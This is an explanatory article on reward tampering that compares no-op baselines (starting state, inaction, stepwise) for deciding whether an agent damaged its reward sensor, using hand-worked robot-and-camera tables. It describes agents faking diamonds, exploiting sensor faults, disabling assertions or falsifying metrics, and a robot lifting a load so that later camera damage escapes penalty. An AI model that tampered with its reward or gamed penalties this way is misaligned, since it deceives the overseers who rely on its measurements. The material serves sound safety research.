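# What counts as "doing nothing" when judging whether an agent damaged its own reward sensor

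## Why blaming an agent for a broken reward sensor needs a comparison

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. A reward sensor is the device or person whose readings determine the reward. It is often physically near the agent, such as a camera pointed at the work or a person with a button.

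When a reward sensor breaks near an agent, the damage alone doesn't show whether the agent caused it. Blaming the agent means claiming that the sensor would have been in better condition if the agent had behaved differently. For an agent that acts at every moment, the alternative is usually some version of doing nothing. "Doing nothing" can be defined in several ways, and whether the agent is to blame for a broken camera can depend on which definition is used.

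### An agent that always acts

Researchers usually model the situation as a Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes this model with the problem in mind. At each numbered time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes one action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, written $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. Each state brings a reward $R_t$. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a standard agent looks for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards. The model assumes that the agent can freely select its actions and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. Everitt and colleagues think this roughly fits the ordinary picture of people, animals and robots, provided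 the time steps are short enough.

In the model, the next state depends on the current state and the action, so a step without an action has no next state. A robot that stands still for one step has taken the action "stand still". We can therefore say what would have happened if the robot had not acted only after choosing which action counts as not acting. That action is usually called the no-op.

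In textbook reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a reward to every state and the agent cannot change that assignment. In a real system, the reward depends on a program that computes it, sensors that feed the program, and perhaps a channel through which a user updates the program. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which the system delivers. If the agent acts in the same environment as these components, some of its actions may affect them.

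Actions that corrupt a reward sensor may not look like sabotage. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave simulated robots sensors that fail under particular movements. One robot collects a bonus when it moves forward fast with high contact forces, which models a motion sensor saturating under load. Another collects one when it runs fast with its front tip low, which models the failure of an optical sensor. The robots have no separate action for breaking the sensor, but some ways of moving their joints set off the fault and raise the reward. The ordinary learning algorithms in the comparison exploited these bonuses at the expense of the intended task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which software agents interfered with their own grading by disabling assertions,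 leaking labels or falsifying intermediate metrics.

### Two kinds of tampering, and the word they share

Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by which part of the reward process the agent influences. In reward function tampering, that part is the program that computes the reward. The user relies on conditions such as the agent leaving the program's source code alone and not corrupting the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers if it influences the program by making one of these conditions fail. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The intended task is to gather only diamonds, but two tiles control how much a rock and a diamond are worth, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and gathers both rocks and diamonds.

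Input tampering corrupts the program's inputs without changing the program itself. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $S_t$ is the features of the world that matter to the task and the observation parameter $\Theta^O_t$ determines how those features appear in the observation. Some variation in the parameter is harmless, as when the agent turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent influences the parameter so that it leaves its intended range. In their second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to the four tiles it sees, and the fakes stay in its view as it moves. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

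The restriction to task-relevant features matters when, for example, the agent holds a picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows exactly what is in front of it, so the relation between the whole state of the world and the image has not changed. But the reward depends on the relation between actual diamonds and the image, which the picture has changed. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction using the older term "wireheading", which means manipulating the measurement process, as opposed to exploiting a badly specified reward that the sensor measured correctly.

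A smashed camera counts as input tampering only if the agent smashed it. An engineer can compare the camera with its specification and find a parameter out of range, but lightning could produce the same reading. The definition also requires that the agent "influences" the parameter, and inspecting the camera can't establish that.

"Influence" has a formal meaning in research on agent incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses $X_d$ for the value a variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$ and all the background circumstances were unchanged. In its example, a program recommends posts to a user, whose opinion after seeing them may differ from the opinion the same user would have formed after seeing apolitical posts. If no chain of causes runs from the decision to $X$, then $X_d = X$ for every $d$, and the decision cannot influence $X$, as *Incentives for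 Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) puts it. A decision has influence on $X$ if at least one alternative decision would have given $X$ a different value.

For blame, "at least one alternative" is too generous. Any robot within reach of a camera has some action that would change the camera's condition, so by this standard it can influence the camera even if it never goes near it. Judging what happened on one occasion requires a particular alternative, which the definition of input tampering does not supply. Everitt and colleagues supply one in a remedy from the reward-tampering paper, in which agents optimise the reward function that would have existed if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. In the grid, that policy walks to the user and stays there. This is a sensible reference point, although walking to the user is not quite doing nothing.

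Experiments need a comparison too. For *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), researchers tested for tampering by giving learning agents an additional reset action, and the mean task score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. They labelled the behaviour "wireheading-like", partly because the agents pressed reset more than once per episode. Late in training, the medians were around 46 to 48 presses per completed episode. These presses took up 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from an agent choosing its actions at random. The researchers call the press criterion weak and rely instead on the gap in scores between agents with the reset action and agents without it.

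### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the idea with a farmer whose colleague slips on wet pavement and breaks an arm. The farmer hypothesizes that the pavement would have been less slippery if the sprinkler had been off. To evaluate this, the farmer keeps the season and that day's rain the same and changes only the sprinkler. The general method has three steps: infer the background circumstances from the evidence, make the one change, and predict the result with everything else following its usual laws.

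Their espresso machine example applies more directly to sensors. When the pressure gauge works, a low reading is good evidence of low boiler pressure. If someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. Because setting a reading is different from observing one, an agent can raise its reward through the sensor without doing any more of the task.

The but-for test uses counterfactuals to identify causes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court of the United States described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have many but-for causes. For example, a collision may depend both on one driver running a red light and on the other failing to signal a turn. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version with three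 conditions: the candidate cause and the outcome both occurred; at least one other value of the candidate would have prevented the outcome; and no smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The phrase "some other value" doesn't specify which alternative to compare against. *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, 2022) illustrates the problem with a dropped glass. If you would otherwise have held on to the glass, it shattered because you dropped it. If you would otherwise have thrown it at the wall, it would have shattered anyway. The test has no determinate result until somebody specifies what you would have done instead. In conversation, people agree on the alternative without mentioning it, but in *Bostock* they did not. To judge the firing of a gay man, one side proposed comparing him with a lesbian employee and the other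 with a straight woman, and the choice decides whether sex made a difference. Negligence law narrows the options through duty, since it compares what happened with a world in which the negligent act did not occur. Nobody has written a comparable list of duties for a robot near a camera, so the no-op has to supply the comparison.

The but-for test also fails in cases that philosophers call preemption, even when the alternative is fixed. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle. The test fails in the same way for a robot that smashes a camera a second before a falling shelf would have crushed it. Woydt and colleagues use a refined test that can also hold other facts at their actual values. If it holds fixed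 the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, come closest to the kind of comparison an acting robot needs. They replace one action in a recorded sequence with a no-op, keep the rest unchanged, and check whether the effect still follows. To handle preemption, they also replace each backup cause as it emerges. They stipulate that the no-op is always possible and has no effect, and leave it to the modeler to ensure this.

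### Baselines, and a robot with a camera

The methods for choosing a comparison come from a different problem. Side effects are the needless disruptions an agent causes while doing its job, such as breaking a vase that stood on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage them by subtracting a penalty from the task reward at each step:

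$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the world actually reached, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state used for comparison, and $d$ measures how far the first departs from the second. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large, but it will walk around the vase, because the shortcut saves only a little time.

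Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the measure of deviation as two separate choices because each causes its own problems. A measure based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, and changing the baseline doesn't fix this. They compare three baselines: the world as it was when the agent began (starting-state), the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start (inaction), and the world as it would be if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing (stepwise inaction).

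No published work appears to apply all three to a reward sensor. The robot and camera that follow are an invention of this reference, a device for working out verdicts by hand, and none of the numbers are experimental findings. The robot acts for six time steps. A camera determines its reward, and the camera's condition runs from 10 (intact) to 0 (destroyed). The charge against the robot is

$$\text{charge} = \max(\text{condition in the baseline} - \text{actual condition},\ 0)$$

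We read the charge once, at the end of step 6, except under the plain stepwise baseline, where we read it after every step and add up the six results.

The formula keeps the measure of deviation fixed so that only the baseline varies. Its cut-off at zero matches the relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, which counts losses and ignores gains, so the charge is zero for a robot that leaves the camera in better condition than the baseline. The formula is crude because it ignores motive and whether the damage raised the reward. It also misses the picture held in front of the lens, which leaves the camera's condition at 10. The penalty used by Krakovna and colleagues steers an agent while it learns, whereas the charge is calculated after the event.

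In the easiest case, only the robot affects the camera. The robot hits it at step 3, the camera's condition falls from 10 to 2, and the robot leaves it alone after that.

| After step | Actual condition | Starting state | Robot idle since the start | Robot idle in this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
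| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The damage charged to the robot is 10 − 2 = 8 when measured against the starting state. It is also 8 when measured against a robot idle since the start, because an untouched camera would still be at 10. The stepwise comparison also totals 8. It gives 0 for steps 1 and 2, 8 for step 3, and 0 for each later step, because the camera is already at 2 by then and one more idle step would not repair it. The but-for test also identifies the blow as the cause, because the camera would have survived if a no-op had replaced the blow and the other five actions had stayed the same.

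The agreement depends on the no-op being an action that leaves the camera alone. If the blow is compared with an equally hard blow from the robot's other arm, the camera ends at 2 either way, so the charge is zero and the robot counts as having done no damage. Nobody would accept that verdict, and the mistake is in the choice of alternative, not the subtraction.

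## Choosing the action that stands for doing nothing

Hitting the sensor equally hard with the other arm clearly doesn't count as doing nothing, but losing power, freezing in place or carrying on with the last movement could each reasonably count. The choice matters a great deal when the robot is driving a car or holding something heavy, and hardly at all when it is standing on the floor with empty hands.

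### Switched off, never switched on, or silent

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Their inaction policy takes this action at every step. One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require knowing the agent's task, because every machine with a power supply can be off. But it does require predicting what happens while the agent is off. They tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where they used a perfect model of the environment to get the outcome of each no-op. An agent that is off in a grid world stays in its square, so being off is the same as holding still, whereas a robot arm without power may sag or drop what it is carrying.

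*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares the actual world with one in which the AI was never successfully turned on. That second world has a definite probability distribution only if the AI might fail to start. In the paper's example, the start signal therefore travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the signal getting through and $\neg X$ is the signal being blocked, the AI has low impact when the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. The designers can make the chance of a blockage as small as they like, because what follows from $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ was.

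People's reactions to the AI not starting complicate this. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal failed, the designers would question their probability estimates and would probably try turning the AI on again, so the world without the AI would not stay that way for long. In the robot example, a technician might come to see why the robot hadn't started and knock the camera over. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, but that would be hard to arrange for a robot that shares a room with its camera.

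The definition also can't supply a stepwise baseline, only an inaction baseline, because "never turned on" describes a robot's whole history and can't apply to step 4 alone.

For a system that acts by producing text, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest an output that we would regard as doing nothing, such as an empty string. Unlike cutting the power, this keeps the machine running, but what happens next depends on how the programmers of the receiving program decided to handle an empty string.

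### What happens when a language model gives no answer

Those decisions are now fairly common because researchers increasingly use language models as agents. The model reads a description of the situation and writes its next action as text. Usually the environment pauses while the model writes, so not answering has no consequences. If the environment keeps running, the researchers have to specify what the agent does when no answer has arrived.

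*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) specifies a null action, in which the environment moves on without any output from the agent. The environment updates after a set number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and applies the null action if the model is still reasoning. This can greatly reduce the agent's reward. In the paper's versions of the games Frogger and Snake, an agent trained only in environments that didn't update until it acted lost at least 97% of its reward under the highest time pressure.

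In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), the harness (the program that connects the model to the task) substitutes "wait" when the model finishes writing without giving a valid action. How much time passes in the meantime depends on the clock the experimenter has chosen: real time, a clock driven by tokens, or a clock that pauses while the model thinks. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a shooting game for several agents, gives each agent its own default action. At every tick, the game uses this default for any agent that hasn't supplied a valid action.

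In these cases the no-op fills a gap, but it can also be a good move. In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models play a bomb-defusal game in which one player sees the bomb and the other has the manual. One puzzle requires the player to hold a button down and wait to release it until a particular digit appears on the timer. The countdown continues during waiting, though, so a pair that waits throughout will lose. *GPTNT* treats waiting as an action in its own right, but it also records any error by the model as waiting. This makes no difference for predicting what happens to the bomb, but it would mislead somebody who read the log as evidence that the model had chosen to wait.

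In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents managing a simulated cluster of servers predict how long an operation will take, then wait by writing an explicit command to sleep for that many seconds. A no-op of this kind needs a set duration, because a sensor may survive ten seconds of neglect but not ten hours.

Ending the turn could also stand for doing nothing. τ-bench tests how agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The scoring program mainly checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent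 Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found that an empty record of actions satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks.

An agent can honestly earn reward by doing nothing. Ending the turn leaves the scoring program alone, as a no-op should when we are judging damage to a sensor. But it also ends the agent's part in everything that follows, so it is closer to switching the agent off for good than to switching it off for one step.

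### Holding still or carrying on

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, chose different defaults for different games. When the model is late in Overcooked, a cooking game, its character stays idle. In Snake and in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it keeps moving in the same direction. Other researchers, discussed below, also used Freeway but took doing nothing to mean staying put, which could change whether a car hits a character halfway across the road.

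"Holding" is ambiguous in the same way for a robot, since it could mean holding a position or repeating the last command. Suppose the no-op is to repeat the last command, and the robot starts swinging its arm at step 2 and hits the camera at step 3, lowering the camera's condition from 10 to 2. At step 2, the robot is compared with one that keeps standing still, and the camera is at 10 either way. At step 3, it is compared with one that keeps swinging, and the camera is at 2 either way, so the robot gets no penalty for the attack.

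If freezing the joints counts as doing nothing at step 3, the penalty is 8, which is much more sensible. Repeating the last command works less well because the robot's previous action becomes the standard for judging its next one, so once it has begun an attack, finishing the attack counts as doing nothing.

Holding a position can conflict with the idea that doing nothing should mean making no effort, because a motor has to keep working against gravity.

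### Least effort, and a formula for self-caused effects

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) gives the most developed account of the no-op as least effort. Its question, how an animal can tell whether it caused a change it senses, comes from biology. Biologists call the self-caused part of a sensation reafference and the externally caused part exafference. The same receptors in your hand give you reafference when you shake a branch and exafference when you rest your hand on a branch while the wind shakes it.

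Wilkins and Stathis separate the two by comparison with a null action, written $\varnothing$. They say the natural choice is often the action that uses the least energy, ideally none, or in a video game the absence of any input from the player. The designer still has to pick it explicitly. The self-caused effect of an action $a$, for an agent that currently observes $x$, is then

$$\delta(a \mid X = x) = E[X'(a) \mid X = x] - E[X'(\varnothing) \mid X = x]$$

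$X'(a)$ is what the agent would observe next if it took action $a$, and $E$ is the average over any randomness. In Wilkins and Stathis's example, an agent tries to move one unit into a space that may be occupied. Compared with doing nothing, the action changes the agent's position by 1 if the space is free and by 0 if it is occupied. Averaged over all situations, the effect equals the probability that the space is free, which describes neither case. They consider the average essentially useless when effects vary this much, and judging blame for one incident requires the conditional version for the same reason.

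If the agent observes the camera's condition and chance plays no part, $\delta$ is the camera's actual condition minus its condition after a null action. The robot's penalty for that step is $-\delta$, or zero if $-\delta$ is negative. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a subtraction of this form in training to penalize actions whose estimated value to the surroundings is lower than that of inaction.

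An agent can't observe both halves of the formula, since it either acted or it didn't, so Wilkins and Stathis train a neural network to predict how the observation will change. The predicted change for the null action is the estimate of the external effect, and subtracting it from the predicted change for the action taken gives the self-caused effect. The agent can check only the sum of these effects against what happened, so the network has to extrapolate from other occasions when the agent did nothing.

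This works only under several assumptions. The agent must sometimes take the null action in the relevant situations (positivity), and no hidden factor must influence both its choice and the result (unconfoundedness). Wilkins and Stathis secure unconfoundedness by assuming that the agent decides based only on its current observation, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for animals. The self-caused effect must also stay the same over time, which fails if, for example, the agent's body ages. They also list faithfulness and consistency, two standard conditions for drawing causal conclusions from data.

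The most important assumption for assigning blame is parallel trends, which means that in a given situation, the external effect is the same whichever action the agent takes. For example, if the wind would move a branch two centimetres when you leave it alone, it must also contribute two centimetres when you pull on it. You can then subtract the wind's contribution to find your own. But if your body blocks the wind while you pull, you would be subtracting movement that the wind didn't cause.

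Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and the null action applies no force. The network recovered both kinds of effect, including the constant pull of gravity. They contrast this with an earlier walking robot that trained on a flat surface and learned gravity as part of its model of its own movements, so it would fail to stabilise itself on Mars. In Freeway, the agent is a chicken that can move forward, move backward or stay still. The network worked from images and separated the chicken's movement from that of the passing cars.

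The third environment imitates experiments in which researchers put an ape on a rotating platform. The agent can turn its view or leave it alone, while cubes move around it and the platform may turn underneath it. When agent and platform turned in opposite directions, much of the visible change cancelled out, but the network still estimated the two turns separately. The platform's colour helped, because it indicated which way the platform was about to turn. The paper presents these results as plots and images, which show the separation clearly but make it hard to judge how good it is. All three experiments concern an action's effect on the very next observation, and Wilkins and Stathis leave multi-step effects for future work.

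Corcoll and Vicente argued in 2020 that a special do-nothing action works badly for estimating effects, because doing nothing also affects what the agent observes. Wilkins and Stathis call this argument a conceptual oversight. They agree that the observation changes but attribute the change to the environment, because by their definition an agent that takes the null action has no causal influence on what it observes next.

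This convention seems fine for learning about one's own body, but it is riskier as a rule for assigning blame because it attributes to the environment whatever the agent set in motion before the current step. In Cartpole, for example, the speed the cart still has from the agent's earlier pushes counts as an external effect.

### When stopping causes the crash

Krakovna and colleagues raise this kind of difficulty with their own no-op. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would result in a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. By the same reasoning, if the car had a reward camera on the dashboard, the agent could smash it on any bend without penalty.

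Naiff and Goel generalize the point to any task that needs an unbroken sequence of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm. In such tasks, an agent is likely to be holding, steering or supporting something, so the objection applies to much useful work.

One repair is to replace the no-op with a safe fallback policy. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they warn that such a policy is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task. A kitchen robot, for example, would need a different fallback. Somebody has to write one for each job and decide what counts as safe. The fixed policy that Everitt and colleagues used, in which the agent walks to the user and stays there, was suitable for one small grid. The main advantage of "switched off" was that it could be defined without knowing the task or what counts as safe in it.

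Another repair is to compare the agent's action with what people expected it to do. Suppose you measure the effect other drivers have on you against a baseline where they all go limp at the wheel. In that baseline, there are crashes everywhere and you are stuck in an enormous traffic jam, so every driver who stays awake counts as having a huge effect on you. Most people would say that ordinary traffic has hardly any effect and that a driver who passes out and causes a pile-up has a large one. Comparing with expectations gives the same answer, because you expected the other drivers to keep driving.

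A defender of inaction can reply that the inaction should start earlier, so that we compare the actual drivers with drivers who never left their garages. Those drivers would not crash, but the roads would also be permanently empty, so every car in front of you would count as an effect because you could otherwise have gone much faster. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since a driver's life has no obvious equivalent to the first step of a training run.

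Expectations are also hard to use, because what would have happened if everything had gone as expected is itself a counterfactual, and working it out requires subjective information that is difficult to collect from people. A person may not even have a single expectation. For example, you can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and still feel that you should have seen it coming. Expectations may therefore be a better guide to what people mean by a large effect than to what a designer should program into a penalty.

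Using the expected action as the default creates another problem for sensor damage. If a robot has smashed a camera every day this week, people will expect it to smash one tomorrow, so doing so would count as no damage. To avoid that, "expected" has to mean what the robot was supposed to do rather than what people would have predicted, which makes the default depend on the robot's duties.

### A load above the camera

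The example of the robot and its camera shows how much can depend on the choice of no-op. At step 2, the robot lifts a heavy load over the camera with one arm, and it holds the load there throughout. At step 4, it deliberately smashes the camera with its other arm, reducing the camera's condition from 10 to 0. If the robot lost power while holding the load, the load would fall and destroy the camera within one step.

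| Step | What the robot does | Actual condition afterwards | If its motors were off in this step only | If it held its position in this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Lifts the load | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Holds the load | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | Smashes the camera | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | Holds the load | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Holds the load | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If doing nothing means motors off, the charge for step 4 is 0 − 0 = 0. The other steps add nothing either, so the total is 0. At step 3 the camera is in better condition than in the comparison, but the formula subtracts nothing for that. If doing nothing means holding position, the charge for step 4 is 10 − 0 = 10, and the total is 10, even though the robot, the blow and the camera are the same in both columns.

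The verdict of 0 is plainly wrong, but for a different reason than in the earlier case of the falling shelf. That shelf was going to crush the camera whatever the robot did. Here the load was secure, and it falls only in the imagined world, because of the action we chose to represent inaction.

The formula of Wilkins and Stathis gives the same zero and helps locate the mistake. The camera loses 10 at step 4. With motors off as the null action, the predicted external effect is also a loss of 10, so the self-caused effect is −10 − (−10) = 0. The formula attributes the whole loss to the surroundings, although nothing in the surroundings touched the camera. The parallel trends assumption fails because the load takes 10 from the camera if the motors are off and nothing if they are on.

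The size of the blow makes no difference. A smash that left the camera at 4 would also incur no penalty, since 4 is better than 0. An agent penalized this way could learn to lift something heavy over the camera first and then damage the camera without penalty. Inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the robot stayed idle after acting, can at least detect the lift at step 2.

Holding position seems to be the right no-op in this case, but that depends on the machine. If the arm has brakes that lock when the power fails, switching the motors off also holds the load, and the two columns match. The effect of an empty command is just as uncertain, because the robot's controller might keep the joints where they are or let them go limp, and only an engineer who knows the controller can say which.

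### Four checks on a proposed no-op

Before using a no-op to assign blame, we can check whether it is available in every state. Khan and colleagues stipulate that theirs is, but this assumption needs care. MOSAIC, a platform for comparing different kinds of agents, includes a passive agent that always tries to do nothing. It looks through an environment's list of actions for the words "still", "noop", "idle", "wait" or "done". If the environment has no such descriptions, it guesses action 0, which isn't a no-op in every environment. In MiniGrid, which does have descriptions, action 0 turns the agent left, and in Procgen it moves the agent down and left. A related problem is that a moving car can't "stay where you are" within one short time step.

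We should also check whether the no-op is safe to repeat, because an inaction policy uses it at every step, while the stepwise comparison uses it only once. A robot can safely hold a load for a second, but if it holds the load until its battery runs out, the load falls. A comparison over a long enough period then goes wrong in the same way as it would with "motors off" as the no-op. Similarly, waiting in the bomb game is safe at first but eventually fatal.

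The third check is whether the no-op itself affects the sensor. Turning the motors off passes when the robot's hands are empty but fails when it is holding a load above the camera, so testing it in one state isn't enough. Some connections are easy to overlook, such as a camera that draws power from the robot's battery and loses it when the robot is switched off. The check excludes only damage caused by the no-op, and outside causes remain in the comparison, so it doesn't assume the robot is at fault. If lightning would have destroyed the camera while the robot held still, the baseline is 0 and holding still remains a valid no-op.

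Finally, someone should define the no-op before an incident occurs. Otherwise, in the load case, people can choose motors off to excuse the robot or holding position to blame it, and cite a respectable definition for either choice. The real-time games avoid this problem because their designers write the default action into the environment before any agent plays. A robot's operator could do the same by recording in advance what the robot does in each likely state when no command arrives.

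## Comparing the sensor with its starting state, or with a world where the agent never acted

After an operator defines a no-op, someone must still decide how long the imagined robot keeps taking it. The inaction baseline assumes the robot takes the no-op from the beginning. The starting-state baseline compares the sensor with its initial state, so it doesn't need an imagined robot.

### How to calculate each charge

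Let $s_0$ be the state of the world when the robot began, $s_t$ the state the world actually reached after $t$ steps, and $c(s)$ the camera's condition in state $s$. The baseline state $s'_t$ is

$$s'_t = s_0 \ \text{(starting state)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s'_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0) \ \text{(inaction)}$$

The second formula follows the notation of Naiff and Goel. $T_\varnothing$ moves the world forward by one step in which the agent takes the no-op, and the superscript means this step is repeated $t$ times. If chance affects the outcome, the result is a range of possible states, but the cases below don't involve chance. With either baseline, the penalty is $\max(c(s'_6) - c(s_6),\ 0)$.

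To measure the damage relative to the starting state, an engineer tests the camera just before the robot's first action and again after step 6, then subtracts. The engineer doesn't need to simulate anything, choose a no-op, or consult the log of the robot's actions.

The inaction baseline takes much more work. The engineer has to record everything at the start that could affect the camera over the next six steps, such as a loose shelf or a dusty air vent. The engineer then simulates the world from that record, with the robot taking six no-ops, and reads the simulated camera at the same step as the real one. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting online as Vika, 2020) points out that this requires knowing how many steps have passed as well as the present state. That is awkward for a learning algorithm that sees only the present state,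 but an investigator with a time-stamped log already has the step count.

The simulation is the weakest part. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) avoided the need for a perfect model by estimating the effects of the no-op from the agent's experience. They assumed that nothing changes in any state where the agent hadn't yet tried it. This worked about as well as an exact model in their small grid worlds, but it could go badly wrong with a camera. If a robot has never stood idle in a dusty room, the estimate will be that its camera stays clean while it is idle, which makes the inaction baseline the same as the starting-state baseline.

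Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the crash problem with no-ops can affect this baseline too, if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. They also distinguish an agent that takes no-ops from one that nobody deployed, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. For example, an idle robot parked between the lens and a sanding machine would block some of the dust.

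### Dust on the lens

Suppose the camera's condition starts at 10 and dust takes off one point at every step, while the robot never touches the camera. After six steps the condition is 4. Comparing this with the starting state gives a penalty of 10 − 4 = 6. Comparing it with a world where the robot never acted gives a penalty of 4 − 4 = 0, because the same dust would have settled there.

The starting-state verdict is wrong here because its formula contains no alternative action, so it measures how much the camera changed but not whether the robot caused the change. It would give the same 6 if the robot had spent the whole time in another building. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock, whose moving hands count as a departure from the starting state although nobody has interfered with it.

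They also suggest choosing between the baselines by what each one assumes. Using the starting state assumes that somebody set up the world the way we want it, while using inaction assumes that somebody set up its processes the way we want them. For a camera in a clean, locked cabinet, the two assumptions are nearly equivalent, because nothing will happen to the camera unless the robot acts. In a workshop they differ, because dust collects on the camera even if the robot does nothing, and few people would say that the operator wanted it to.

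A few variations show how the two penalties change when the robot does affect the camera. A blow to the camera permanently takes off 3 points, and wiping the lens after each step removes the dust from that step.

| What the robot does | Final condition | Charge against starting state | Charge against inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the camera alone | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Hits it once | 1 | 9 | 3 |
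| Wipes it after every step | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wipes it after every step and hits it once | 7 | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, the inaction baseline correctly separates the effect of the blow from that of the dust. In the last row, it misses the same 3 points of damage because the robot also saved 6 points by wiping. The starting state gives the right answer there, but only because the wiping happened to cancel the dust.

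A penalty of zero against the inaction baseline therefore doesn't mean that the camera is fine or that the robot behaved well. Vika describes the baseline as what happens by default, not what should happen, and its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that side-effects research uses baselines to measure an agent's impact, not to evaluate its performance. If wiping the lens was the robot's job, someone may still fault the robot for what happened in the first row.

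### The shelf and the prop

In the next case, a shelf above the camera is about to give way. Without the robot, it would fall at step 3 and destroy the camera. The robot props the shelf up at step 2, then pulls the prop away at step 5.

| Step | What the robot does | Actual condition afterwards | Starting state | Robot idle since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 10 |
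| 2 | Props up the shelf | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Stands still | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | Pulls the prop away | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Stands still | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Compared with the starting state, the penalty is 10 − 0 = 10. Compared with inaction, it is 0 − 0 = 0, because the camera is also broken in the world where the robot never acted.

The starting-state charge would still be 10 if the robot had stood still for all six steps and let the shelf fall. The rescue and the pull don't affect the charge, so it can't be evidence that the pull was to blame. 10 looks like the better answer because most people would say that the robot destroyed a working camera at step 5.

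A penalty of zero is right for an owner who wants to know whether having the robot left them worse off, because the camera lasted two steps longer than it would have without the robot. But the inaction baseline measures only that overall difference. From step 3 onwards the baseline camera is at 0, so nothing the robot does to the real camera can produce a penalty, even destroying it at step 5. To isolate the effect of the pull, we have to start the comparison just before it, as the stepwise baseline does.

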